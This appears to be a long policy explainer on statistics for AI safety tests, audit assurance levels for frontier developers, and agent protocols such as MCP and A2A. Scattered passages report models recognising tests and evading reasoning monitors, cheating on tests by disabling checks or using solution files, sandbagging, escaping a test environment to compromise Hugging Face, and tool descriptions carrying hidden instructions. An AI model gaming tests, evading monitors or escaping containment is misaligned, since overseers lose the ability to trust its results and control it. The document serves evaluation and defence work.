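A test's scoring rule has to match the claim the test is meant to support. A model that succeeds in 10% of its attempts at a task has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. The 10% figure is the relevant one for a customer who needs the task done the first time, while the 65% figure is more relevant to someone worried about attackers, who can usually try again. When another model scores the results, the network wants testers to compare a sample of its scores with human judgements, which is a modest precaution given how much the choice of scorer can change a safety result.

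An average can also hide how consistent a system is. One AI agent might always complete the same 80 tasks out of 100 and never the other 20, while another has an 80% chance of completing each task. Both average 80%, but the second has only about a one-in-three chance of completing any given task five times in a row. Princeton researchers sent NIST their findings on agent reliability in *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026).

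The uncertainty in a test score depends on what the score is meant to describe. NIST AI 800-3, a publication on the statistics of AI tests announced in NIST's *New Report*, separates accuracy on the exact questions in a test from accuracy on all questions of that kind. If a model gets 70 out of 100 questions right and gives the same answers every time, its accuracy on those questions is exactly 70%, but its accuracy on similar questions could plausibly be anywhere from about 61% to 79%. Auditors nearly always want the second figure, while developers often publish the first without a margin of error. NIST also favours statistical models that account for each question's difficulty. ExecutiveGov notes that these can measure uncertainty more precisely if the analyst specifies them correctly.

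Finally, the report has to include enough detail for somebody else to repeat the test. The network asks testers to record the model's version, all the settings, whether the safeguards were on, and which company ran the model, since the same model can give noticeably different results with different providers. It also asks them to keep complete logs of what the model did and how the scorer marked it.

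### Which guidance exists, and what is still a draft

The table lists the main government documents. None of them is binding, and none sets a pass mark.

| Document | Issued by | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-1 | US CAISI | How developers should manage the risk of misuse | Second public draft, January 2025 |
| NIST AI 800-2 | US CAISI | Automated tests of models and agents | Initial public draft, January 2026 |
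| NIST AI 800-3 | US CAISI and a NIST laboratory | Statistics for analysing test results | Published, February 2026 |
| NIST AI 200-2 | NIST | How an organisation can design its own tests | Initial public draft, August 2026 |
| NIST SP 2400-801 | US CAISI | Whether AI makes people better at a task | Initial public draft, November 2026 |
| *Best Practice* | International network | Running existing automated tests of models | Complete, July 2026 |
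| Elicitation protocol and Engineering Playbook | UK AISI | Practical methods for testers | Published as working advice |

The first of these drafts, on NIST's *Guidelines* (2024) page, concerns risk management more than testing. The central American document is NIST AI 800-2, which covers choosing a test, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on the January draft until 31 March 2026, and the international network was still citing that draft in July.

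The network's guide builds on this draft and covers elicitation in more detail. It is aimed at outside testers who use tests written by others, and it does not cover how to interpret the results. UK AISI has put more effort into tools than into formal documents. Its *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) mentions its new Engineering Playbook, and the network's guide recommends Inspect, UK AISI's free testing software, and refers readers to UK AISI's elicitation protocol. The American, network and British materials share much of their advice, so a tester could follow all three without contradiction. The American draft is the best on reporting, the network's guide is the best short introduction, and the British material is the most useful for writing code.

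After US CAISI hosted the network in December 2025, NIST said that the preliminary consensus reflected much of CAISI's own work and that CAISI would keep advocating for American interests. China, which has several leading developers, is not a member of the network.

The gaps in the network's guide matter more than the differences. The guide does not cover attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of AI agents, tests of how a model tends to behave, or studies of whether a model helps people do something dangerous. An auditor of an advanced model would need all of these. The network says its guide covers the tests that new outside testers will probably run first. That is a sensible start, but a tester could follow the guide fully and still learn little about the developer's claim about break-ins.

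US CAISI has begun to fill a gap in testing standards with NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft with a comment period ending on 22 February 2027. "SI" stands for super intelligence, the term the White House has adopted for AI, and "uplift" is how much a model's help improves what people can do. Uplift studies are expensive because they need human participants. If 10 of 50 novices complete a task with a model's help, and 4 of 50 complete it with only an internet search, the model seems to have raised the success rate from 8% to 20%. But with groups this small, the 95% confidence interval runs from a drop of about one percentage point to a rise of about 25. A government might have to use a result this uncertain to decide whether a model is dangerous.

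Other American documents leave the choice of method to the tester. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes the NIST AI 200-2 draft as a four-stage way for organisations to build assessments that suit their own needs. NIST's *Outline* for a future standard on AI testing puts specific methods in an appendix, partly because some of them aren't mature. However, a standard without methods would not make two laboratories' results comparable.

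The government has also finished a testing framework that outsiders can't use. The White House completed it in August, weeks after AI agents had broken into companies' systems, according to Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (2026). In September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) that the White House had not released it. There are good reasons to keep test questions secret, but few to keep the whole method secret. An independent auditor can't check a model against criteria that only the government and the developers have read.

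### What 3,000 clean runs can prove

Many safety claims are about something that should almost never happen. Suppose a tester runs a model 3,000 times and sees no dangerous answer. If the model fails with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is approximately 3/n.

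If 3,000 runs produce no failures, the upper limit on the true failure rate is about 1 in 1,000, because a higher rate would produce at least one failure in more than 95% of tests of this size. A single failure would raise the limit to about 1 in 630. Lowering the limit to 1 in a million would take three million runs without a failure, which would cost $150,000 at five cents per run.

The figure of 1 in 1,000 also assumes that the runs are independent and that the scorer detects every dangerous answer. If the tester used 300 different prompts ten times each, and the model always responds to a given prompt the same way, there were only 300 independent runs and the limit is 1 in 100. If the scorer detects only 80% of dangerous answers, the limit is about 1 in 800 even with 3,000 independent runs. A standard should therefore require testers to report the number of runs, the number of different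 prompts and the scorer's error rate.

Attackers cause a more serious problem, because they don't choose prompts at random. A model might refuse every dangerous request except those written in an unusual cipher, which one ordinary request in a million uses. A random test of 3,000 prompts would have about a 0.3% chance of including the cipher. But an attacker who discovers it will succeed every time and can tell others, so a low failure rate on ordinary requests doesn't show that the model is safe against attackers.

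Even an attacker with no special knowledge can keep trying. At a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, about 700 independent attempts give a 50% chance of success. Software can make that many attempts in minutes unless the developer notices.

An upper limit on the failure rate is useful for accidents as long as the test prompts resemble real use. For deliberate misuse, it is better to report how much effort testers spent trying to break the safeguards without succeeding. A reader learns more about the danger from "Five experienced testers spent 200 hours and found no reliable method" than from the results of 3,000 random prompts, even though the statement doesn't give a probability. ISO and IEC's draft on testing text-generating systems covers this kind of red teaming. Until it is ready, each tester decides how many hours are enough.

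### Models that recognise a test, and tests that wear out

These calculations also assume that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. Evidence from 2026 weakens that assumption. OpenAI's report on GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026), found more signs than before that the model recognized when it was being tested. In some tests, it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

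Suppose a model recognises 90% of test prompts and always behaves well when it does. Only 300 of the 3,000 clean runs would be evidence of its ordinary behaviour, and the upper limit would rise from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. If it recognised every prompt, none of the runs would be evidence of its behaviour in use. This is an extreme case, since a model may recognise a test and behave no differently, but the tester can't tell which runs to discount. The network recommends reporting any awareness of testing that the model puts into words, but warns that a model may be aware without mentioning it and that measuring unstated awareness is an open problem.

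Testers can make their prompts look more like real use, for example by adapting genuine conversations. They can also examine the model's internals for signs that it recognizes it is being tested, but this requires much deeper access than most testers have. Neither method is reliable enough yet for a standard to require it as proof. A standard could already require testers to check whether the model recognizes it is being tested and to publish what they find.

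Models can also score well without doing the task, for example by looking up the answers online, switching off a check that they are failing, or using a solution file left in the test environment. The network recommends isolating the model from the internet where possible and searching the logs for cheating. Isolation is also a safety measure. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* notes that the OpenAI models that compromised Hugging Face had escaped from a test environment.

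Published tests also lose their value as models improve. SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real faults in software, was for a time the best-known measure of programming ability. OpenAI launched it in August 2024 but said in February 2026 that it was no longer useful, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). Models had seen some of the problems in training, which raised their scores, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions, which lowered them, so nobody could tell whether a score of 80% overstated or understated a model's true ability.

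NIST has responded with a programme called AI Technology Evaluation. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reported its launch in July. NIST tests models on unseen data, beginning with models that handle both images and text. Keeping the data secret could let a faulty marking key go unnoticed for years, as it could with Scale's private chemistry questions. To catch such errors, a trusted reviewer could inspect a sample without publishing it.

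A standard that specifies particular test questions will probably be out of date before its first revision. A better standard would set rules for choosing questions, keeping some of them secret, checking the marking, and deciding when a test is no longer useful.

### How much an audit can establish

Testing a model is only part of an audit. Brundage and colleagues set out the most detailed plan for auditing frontier developers, the companies whose general-purpose systems are no more than a year behind the best. Miles Brundage, formerly head of policy research at OpenAI, leads AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes such audits. The paper came out with AVERI's launch in January 2026. Many of his co-authors work for organisations that already test models and could gain business from the plan.

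The paper's central idea is that an audit can be right about the system it examined and still give a false picture of the company. An auditor might find that a public chatbot is well protected while the company's own engineers use a more capable model with fewer safeguards. The company might change a filter after the audit. Or the company might protect the public product well but keep the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, on a poorly secured server where they could be stolen.

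To make clear what each audit can rule out, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | Access | What the auditor can conclude | What could still be wrong | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, a few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, with filters on or off; some internal documents | Standard tests found no dangerous ability or glaring fault | The company's documents may not match its practice | $300,000–$600,000 |
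| AAL-2, at least several months | Some model internals, training and test logs, computing records, past incidents and staff interviews | The company followed its own rules in the areas sampled and did not select only favourable results | Areas outside the sample; hidden systems; skilled fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, several years | Full access to all models, data, decisions and relevant staff | No major undisclosed training, and very little concealment | Tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
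| AAL-4, continuous | As AAL-3, plus checks on the computer hardware and unannounced inspections | The company is not deceiving the auditors, even if it has tried to | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, auditors mostly have to rely on what the company tells them. At AAL-2, they repeat some of the company's internal tests to check the results, and compare the model they tested with the one customers receive. They also look for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs worse than it can. At AAL-3, auditors can examine anything. In the paper, AAL-4 is meant for cases such as a treaty between the United States and China, where each side would assume the other might cheat.

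Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all frontier developers and, soon, AAL-2 for the most advanced ones. In January, they thought that AAL-2 would be possible by the middle of 2026, AAL-3 perhaps in early 2027 and AAL-4 perhaps in late 2027, if large investments began quickly. They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

The levels are useful mainly because they stop a company from presenting a three-week test as proof that its model is safe. But real audits don't always fit them. Transluce's review at OpenAI lasts six weeks, like a typical AAL-1 audit, yet the access it gives Transluce's staff to internal testing is closer to AAL-2. An audit report should therefore list the access the auditor had and treat the level as a summary.

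Developers describe outside checks more cautiously. Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body whose members include leading developers, accepts that outside assessments can build confidence in safety claims and add independence and expertise, "where appropriate". It insists that they complement a company's own safety work rather than replace it. That is correct, because an auditor who visits for a month can't run a safety programme. But this leaves open who should decide when an outside check is appropriate, and the company shouldn't decide when the check might delay its product.

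### What the law now requires

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, but does not require them to use outside evaluators. Developers that sign the Code of Practice agree to give researchers access. They also agree to have qualified independent evaluators test each such model, unless they can show that it is similar to one already proven safe. According to the network's guide, the code requires evaluations to have internal validity (the test was sound), external validity (the result holds in real use) and reproducibility.

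The code has an exception for developers that can't find a qualified evaluator. They must search early, for example through a public call that stays open for 20 working days, and can continue without an evaluator if nobody suitable applies. They must then allow for the extra uncertainty when they decide whether the risk is acceptable. The exception is reasonable while there are few evaluators, but a developer that offers poor terms could quite easily qualify for it because no suitable evaluator applies.

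The Act lets most providers of high-risk systems assess their own products, so its rules for those systems do not generally require independent auditors. Fortune (2026) reported that some readers nonetheless infer a need for them from those rules and the code together.

No US federal law requires outside evaluation of advanced models, and state laws vary. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish their approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and to disclose how far outside evaluators took part in assessing a new model. It doesn't require developers to use outside evaluators, so a developer could apparently comply by reporting that none were involved. New York's RAISE Act largely follows California's approach. Illinois goes further and will require annual third-party audits from 2028.

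Disclosure alone can still change behaviour, because customers and journalists will notice a company that reports no outside testing when its rivals do. But it works only if readers can tell a serious evaluation from a superficial one. State legislators could make these laws much more useful by requiring developers to disclose what access they gave evaluators, how long the evaluators had and any limits on publishing the results.

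### The shortage of auditors

Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full time on independent safety assessments of frontier AI. When they wrote, METR had between 21 and 50 staff and Apollo Research between 15 and 20. Many of these people also do research, and most organisations specialise. Apollo Research concentrates on deception, for example, and SecureBio on biological risks.

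The severity of the shortage depends on the level of audit. If an AAL-2 audit occupied ten people for six months, 300 specialists doing nothing else could complete 60 a year, more than enough for today's frontier developers. But if an AAL-3 audit needed 30 people at each company all year, ten companies would need all 300. These staffing figures are illustrative, but they are consistent with the judgement of Brundage and colleagues that outsiders could soon provide broad coverage at the lower levels and could not meet demand at the highest.

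Expanding auditing too quickly is also risky. When a law such as Illinois's creates demand for a fixed number of audits, inexperienced firms have a strong reason to offer cheap ones. Brundage and colleagues propose accrediting auditors at several levels and letting a lead auditor hire specialists. They also want a body that inspects the auditors, modelled on the one Congress set up for financial auditors in 2002 after the Enron accounting scandal. Governments could help by paying for training and by letting several developers rely on one test of a common component, so that auditors don't repeat work.

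### When the audited company pays

A developer that chooses and pays its auditor can reward a lenient one with another contract. Even honest auditors may then decide doubtful cases in the client's favor, or strict ones may gradually lose business. Brundage and colleagues cite the "rubber stamping" that they say occurred in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis. Philanthropists currently pay for some AI assessments, which removes the direct conflict of interest, but donors can lose interest and some own shares in developers.

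A levy would end an auditor's financial dependence on the particular company it audits. Every frontier developer would pay into a fund, and an independent body would use it to hire auditors. For example, a levy of 0.1% on combined revenue of $50 billion would raise $50 million a year, enough for 50 audits at the lowest AAL-2 price. The weak point is control of the fund, because an industry body could choose lenient auditors for every developer.

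The best evidence is for having someone other than the audited company assign the auditor, and it comes from the pollution experiment in Gujarat. But the researchers changed several things at once, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from random assignment, central payment or the fear of being caught in a recheck. A cautious regulator would therefore adopt all the changes together.

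Random assignment of auditors would also be harder in AI. Any competent pollution auditor can take a reading from a chimney, but an expert on deception can't replace an expert on viruses. The assigning body could choose at random within each speciality, but some may have only two or three qualified teams, and a developer would soon know all of them.

Insurers could pay for audits instead, an option Brundage and colleagues think deserves particular attention because an insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk. That incentive works for ordinary losses, but an insurer whose policy pays at most $500 million has little financial reason to find out whether a disaster would cost $1 billion or $100 billion. Insurers would therefore probably pay too little for audits of the worst risks.

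Public testers such as UK AISI take no fee from the companies whose models they test, and can use secret information about threats that a private firm could not. But they depend on government support, and a government that wants its country's AI industry to succeed also has an interest in the results.

The most promising arrangement is a levy with assigned auditors and random rechecks, with public testers handling subjects that involve state secrets. Nobody has tried it on AI developers, and Brundage and colleagues decline to recommend any payment model until there is more evidence. Illinois could provide some evidence by assigning auditors to a random half of the companies in its first year and comparing their reports with those from the other half, although with so few companies the comparison would be suggestive at best. Developers could still influence auditors after a change in who pays,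 because they could refuse access to the next model to an auditor who publishes an embarrassing report. The body that assigns the auditors would therefore need the power to decide which auditors get access.

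## Interoperability standards for AI agents

An auditor with full access to one developer may still see only part of what an AI agent did, because agents do much of their work through other companies' software. An agent that books a trip might use the systems of an airline, a hotel and a bank. It can do this only if the makers of these systems have agreed on how to exchange information, and those agreements also affect how much of the agent's activity an auditor can reconstruct afterwards.

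### What the makers have to agree on

Suppose an office manager needs 52 chairs and asks an AI agent to buy any the company doesn't already have, for no more than £6,000. The agent has to check the company's stock, order from a supplier and pay through a payment company. Without shared rules, engineers would have to write separate code to connect each agent to each service. Ten agents and 20 services could need 200 such connections. With a common protocol, each agent and service would need to implement only that protocol, which makes 30 implementations in total.

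The makers have to settle four things. The agent needs a way to find the supplier and learn what it sells. Both sides need a format for the order and the reply. The supplier needs proof of which agent is placing the order, whom it acts for and what that person has allowed. Each company has to record its part of the transaction in a form that somebody can later match with the other companies' records.

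Two industry protocols now handle finding and ordering fairly well. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an AI application to tools and data, and Agent2Agent (A2A) connects agents to one another. Both depend heavily on other standards for proof and records.

### Checking the stock with MCP

In MCP, a "server" is a program that offers tools, such as a search of the company's stock database. The agent's application first requests a list of the server's tools, which gives each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and the inputs it accepts. The application passes this list to the model, which selects a tool called "check_stock" and fills in "office chair" and "Leeds" as the inputs.

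The application then sends the request. In the sample request in Model Context Protocol (2026), the project's announcement of the current version, a header names the tool and the body contains the inputs. If the company restricts access, the request also carries a token that the server checks. If the server needs more information, such as whether to count damaged chairs, it returns a question. The application gets the manager's answer and resends the original request with the answer attached. Finally, the server reports 12 chairs in storage, and the model calculates that it must buy 40.

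Until July 2026, the Model Context Protocol required an application and a server to open a session before exchanging requests, and the server had to remember that session. Each request now contains what the server needs, so any of a company's machines can answer it. The maintainers made this change for reliability, but it should also make a single logged request easier for an auditor to interpret. Model Context Protocol (2026), the project's list of changes, recommends but does not require including the application's name in each request. The name does not prove the application's identity, because the application supplies it.

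### Ordering the chairs with A2A

The supplier's agent runs on different software from the buyer's. The supplier publishes an "agent card", a file that lists what the agent can do, how to contact it and which credentials it requires. The supplier can sign the card cryptographically, so the buyer's software can check who issued it and whether anyone has altered it. A valid signature doesn't show that the supplier is honest or that its agent works well.

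The buyer's agent sends a message asking for 40 chairs delivered to Leeds for under £6,000. The supplier's agent can answer at once or open a task with its own number and status. If it needs to know the colour, it sets the status to "input required" and waits. The buyer's agent can check on the task or receive updates, and it gets an order confirmation at the end.

The Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts both protocols, explains in a walkthrough of one such exchange that the protocol doesn't cover what the supplier's agent does internally. Competitors can therefore work together without revealing their systems, and many would probably refuse to take part otherwise. But the auditor can't tell from the messages alone how the supplier's agent interpreted the order. A2A also standardises the format of messages more than their contents. If the supplier sells chairs in boxes of four, nothing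 in the protocol prevents its agent from reading "40" as 40 boxes.

### Origins and adoption

Anthropic published MCP in November 2024, and Google announced A2A in April 2025. Both companies later gave their protocols to the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) describes how A2A then moved into the same part of the Linux Foundation as MCP.

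| Date | MCP | A2A |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Anthropic publishes the first version | |
| March 2025 | Second version adds optional authorisation rules | |
| April 2025 | | Google announces the protocol |
| June 2025 | Third version lets servers ask users for information | Google donates it to the Linux Foundation |
| August 2025 | | IBM merges its rival protocol into A2A |
| November 2025 | Fourth version; project formalises its governance | |
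| December 2025 | Anthropic donates it to the Agentic AI Foundation | |
| March 2026 | | Version 1.0, the first stable one, adds signed agent cards |
| July 2026 | Fifth version removes sessions and tightens authorisation | |
| August 2026 | | Joins the Agentic AI Foundation |

The adoption figures are large but hard to interpret. MCP's main software kits receive almost 500 million downloads a month, and Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports a fourfold increase during the year to July. An automated build system can download the same kit many times a day, so there are far fewer users than downloads. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations* (2026) counts the organisations that support A2A, but support can mean anything from a public endorsement to daily use.

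Some uses of A2A are substantial. Huawei has made it the standard way for its phone assistant, Celia, to pass tasks to agents inside apps. WeChat is among the first major apps to connect to such assistants, letting users start calls or send messages through them.

### Proving whom an agent acts for

Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorisation establishes what they may do. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post from August 2026, describes how companies rushing to use agents get both wrong. The office manager might give the agent her own password. The supplier's log would then show that she placed the order, and nobody could tell her actions from the agent's. Or an engineer might give the agent an API key, a long-lived code that works for anyone who has it. People often leave these keys unprotected in configuration files, and they usually give access to far more of a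 service than the agent needs.

Better methods already exist, many of them from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. Its OAuth protocol lets the manager approve a short-lived token for one service without revealing her password. An extension called Rich Authorization Requests can narrow the permission from "make payments" to "pay this supplier up to £6,000". Another, DPoP, ties the token to a secret key, so a thief who copies only the token can't use it.

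Asking the manager to approve every step protects less than it seems to. NIST warns that people who see too many approval requests start to click "allow" without thinking, and that an agent could use such a request to obtain a password. Approving one plan with clear limits would probably be safer than approving 30 separate steps.

Delegation through several agents is harder. WorkOS, which sells login software, notes that NIST considers how permission should pass from one agent to a second and then a third an open question. The third agent's host needs to know that the authority came from the manager and that no agent passed on more authority than it had. Two IETF drafts are relevant: WIMSE deals with the identity of programs that run across several systems, and Transaction Tokens would carry the original permission through a chain of calls. Since 2025, a community group at the World Wide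 Web Consortium (W3C) has discussed how agents could find and identify one another, but such groups don't issue official W3C standards.

The protocols' maintainers regard identity as their biggest unresolved problem, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *Maintainer Roundtable at AGNTCon*, an October 2026 account of a public discussion. Companies usually vet employees slowly and then give them broad, lasting access. Agents need narrow access that a company can grant quickly and withdraw easily, but MCP relies on a version of OAuth designed for people.

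Idit Levine of the software company Solo.io said she worried most about agents that nobody supervises, such as one run by a teenager. Identity standards don't solve this, because a person who builds an agent to attack others has no reason to identify it honestly. Services could turn away agents without credentials, but NIST points out that a service may struggle to tell an agent from a person, especially when the agent uses that person's password.

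### The US AI Agent Standards Initiative

The US government's main response is the AI Agent Standards Initiative, which US CAISI launched on 17 February 2026. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes the work under its three pillars. The first is industry-led standards, for which NIST holds technical meetings, looks for gaps and writes voluntary guidelines, while promoting American leadership in international standards bodies. The second is open protocols, where NIST tries to remove barriers to interoperability and the National Science Foundation funds the development and security of open-source projects. The third is research on agent identity and security testing.

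The early work was mostly questions. In January, US CAISI asked for information about agent security, warning in the Federal Register (2026) that attackers could hijack agents. In February, NIST's *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) asked whether an agent's identity should last for one task or stay fixed, and how companies should issue and revoke its keys. NIST also planned listening sessions on what keeps particular industries from using agents. GovCIO reports that one US CAISI project covers healthcare, financial services and education.

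*Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026), published in May, reports wide agreement that agents bring new security threats and that concern about security is holding back adoption. Respondents thought established security principles still applied but needed adapting. They wanted the government to offer practical guidance, help organisations share information and promote standards.

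NIST has since published the August post on identity, and *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) followed in October with design principles. In November, NIST (2026) released a draft classification of attacks on agents, with comments due by 18 December. The classification should help auditors compare reports from different companies.

By early December, NIST's initiative had produced useful groundwork but no finished standard for agent identity. That is reasonable after less than ten months, and NIST wants industry to write the protocols. However, A2A's first stable version and MCP's redesign both came out before NIST's first post on identity, so its advice came too late to shape either. Gunter Ollmann of Cobalt Labs said in SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026) that standards won't prevent abuse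 without continuous testing and simulated attacks. His company sells security testing, but he is right that an agent with valid credentials can still do harm.

### Tracing a purchase across three companies

Suppose the supplier delivers 160 chairs, the payment company charges £19,200, and the buyer hires an auditor to find out what went wrong.

When the purchase began, the buyer's software created a trace identifier, a random 32-character code, and sent it with every request. The format comes from Trace Context, a W3C standard. According to mcp.directory's *MCP 2026-07-28*, MCP's current version documents how to include these identifiers, and A2A messages can carry them too. The auditor can therefore use the same code to request records from all three companies.

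The buyer's log contains the manager's instructions, the stock check and the message asking for 40 chairs for under £6,000. The supplier's log shows that its agent ordered 40 boxes of four chairs, at £480 a box. The payment company's log contains a valid token that let the buyer's agent spend up to £25,000. The auditor has found that the supplier's agent misread the quantity and ignored the price limit, and that the buyer gave its own agent a much broader permission to pay than this purchase required.

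The auditor succeeded only because all three companies had kept the records. Operators of large computer systems often save just a sample to reduce costs. If each company had independently kept a random 10%, the chance that all three had kept records of this purchase would be one in a thousand. Trace Context includes a marker that helps companies save the same sample, but they can ignore it. At the maintainers' discussion, panellists said that customers who use agents now require full logging.

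The identifier also doesn't prove that a record is true, because the supplier could edit its log before handing it over. Signed records are harder to alter. Google designed the Agent Payments Protocol, which works with A2A, around signed statements of what a customer has authorised. A signed limit of £6,000 could have let the payment company block the charge. Andy Kotz reports for the Center for Cybersecurity Policy that two industry coalitions have asked NIST for durable logs that separate what a person intended from what the agent did.

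The auditor might also have no right to see the other companies' logs. The EU AI Act will require companies to keep the logs of high-risk systems for at least six months, but an agent that buys chairs isn't a high-risk system. The buyer would need contracts that require the supplier and the payment company to keep and share their records.

A common format matters more as the number of records grows. The Agentic AI Foundation's *AI Governance in Regulated Industry*, a case study by the payments company MoonPay and its software supplier, describes a system covering more than 200 MCP servers and 60,000 agent sessions. An auditor could not read that many sessions, but software could search them all for payments above an approved limit.

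### Incident reports and compliance records

It isn't obvious whether the chair order counts as a security incident. Traditional definitions mostly concern people who get into systems without permission, and this agent had a valid token. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agent Systems*, a review of the comments sent to NIST, says that Anthropic and Microsoft pointed out this problem in the existing federal definitions.

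NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) gives companies that train or test highly capable agents a new definition of a "control incident", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that breach the operator's limits. Its ten voluntary practices include keeping evidence, notifying the government and sharing information publicly. The agencies published it in October, about three months after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face.

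The definition excludes cases where an attacker directs the agent. If someone had hidden a false instruction in the supplier's catalogue, the oversized order would not be a control incident, even though the buyer would have suffered the same loss. Companies often don't know the cause of an incident in the first few days, so a shared reporting format should start with facts such as the time, the systems involved, the permissions in use and the damage. Investigators could add the category later.

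Some commenters also want a public database of AI vulnerabilities, modelled on the one that gives each known software flaw its own number. If the supplier's agent misreads quantities because of a fault in a widely used model, other suppliers could look up the fault by its number and check whether their own agents have it.

Machine-readable compliance records would help with routine checks. NIST already has a format for security controls, OSCAL, that lets software read what a company promised to do, how it does it and what an assessor found. A similar record for an AI agent could include a rule that any order over £5,000 needs human approval, with links to the logs of every such order. An auditor's software could then check all those orders instead of a sample. The software could not determine whether £5,000 was a sensible limit, and a company could fill in every field correctly but leave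 an agent out of its records.

### Whether industry protocols are really faster

By dates alone, industry protocols develop much faster than formal standards. MCP went through five versions in 20 months, and A2A reached its first stable version 11 months after its announcement. ISO/IEC 42001 took 40 months, but it covers how a whole organisation manages AI, so OAuth 2.0 is a fairer comparison because it is also a protocol. The IETF took 30 months to move OAuth 2.0 from the first working group draft in April 2010 to publication in October 2012. This comparison still favours the companies because it leaves out the time they spent on their protocols in private.

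The early versions also lacked features that a formal committee would probably have required. Jaiswal (2026) explains in *MCP 2026-07-28* that MCP began as a way for one application to talk to a server on the same computer, where authorisation matters less. Companies soon wanted to connect to servers over the internet, but MCP had no access rules until March 2025, so a company that did this in December 2024 had to devise its own. A2A took 11 months to add signed agent cards, and MCP had no documented way to carry trace identifiers until its fifth version.

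On a stricter count that includes these parts, MCP took 20 months rather than none. That is still faster than OAuth, but partly because MCP used OAuth for authorisation and Trace Context for linking logs. The July 2026 version also adopted a 2022 IETF rule that stops attackers from tricking an application into using the wrong login server. Industry protocols can develop quickly partly because standards bodies have already done some of the slow work.

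Releasing a protocol early has an advantage, since thousands of developers find problems that a committee might never imagine. MCP's maintainers, for example, removed sessions because people running large services had found them a nuisance. But companies that adopt a protocol before its security is ready put themselves and their customers at risk, and the customers usually don't know which version a company is using.

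### Whether early mistakes become permanent

Wide adoption can make a poor design hard to replace, because everyone who depends on it must change at once. MCP's history is fairly reassuring, because its maintainers removed the opening handshake and sessions in July 2026 even though the protocol had almost half a billion monthly downloads. But *MCP 2026-07-28 Goes Stateless* (2026), a post by the software vendor Hyrax, warned that every MCP server in use now needed migration work.

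That may have been the last easy opportunity. The project now promises that features it plans to remove will keep working for at least 12 months. This is fair to businesses, but it can keep a weak feature in use for another year. For example, the old method by which unknown applications register themselves with a login server still works, although the maintainers have chosen a replacement and will remove the old method in a later version. Some companies will run old servers for even longer.

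Other weaknesses are harder to remove because they are part of how models use tools. A model reads a tool's description as text, so a malicious toolmaker can hide instructions in it. MCP lets toolmakers label their tools as read-only or destructive, but the Model Context Protocol blog describes these labels as hints. An application that trusts them is still exposed to dishonest toolmakers, who can label a destructive tool as read-only. Better protocol rules can limit the damage, for example by restricting what a tool can access, but a full solution would probably require models that reliably distinguish information from commands.

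### Who controls the changes

The Agentic AI Foundation argues that a neutral host frees users from dependence on one company's product decisions. This is partly true. Anthropic can't withdraw MCP or start charging for it, and people from competing companies help to run it, including Nick Cooper of OpenAI, who is one of its core maintainers. Anyone can read the specification for free and propose changes.

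The foundation's board controls its budget and decides which projects to host, but each project makes its own technical decisions. Under MCP's rules, formalised in November 2025, a small group of core maintainers decides on proposals, and the lead maintainers can veto them. David Soria Parra of Anthropic, who co-invented the protocol, is a lead maintainer. Anthropic therefore has less power over MCP than when it owned the protocol, but more than any one country has over an ISO standard.

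Unhappy users can copy the specification and develop their own version, as with other open-source projects. That threat restrains the maintainers only somewhat, because a protocol is useful only if other people use it too. An auditor who wanted better logs could not start a rival protocol the way a company the size of Google could.

Auditors' needs can therefore easily come second to those of the companies that build agents. Faster servers save these companies money, while complete records cost money to store and may later reveal the companies' mistakes. Governments could correct some of this without taking over the protocols. The National Science Foundation already funds the security of open-source projects under the initiative, and a grant could pay a maintainer to work on audit records. Public agencies could also refuse to buy agents that don't keep these records.

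## Who takes part in writing standards and who pays for it

Companies strongly influence agent protocols, partly because they employ many of the people who maintain them. Formal standards have a similar problem. In principle, anyone with relevant knowledge can join a committee through a national standards body, but the committee doesn't pay its experts and the work takes years.

### How attendance shapes a text

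Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties explains in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) that a working group often starts without a draft and openly calls for contributions. A company that already has an internal policy on testing for bias can submit it, and the other experts then argue over the company's text. The company has less to change if the final standard stays close to that policy.

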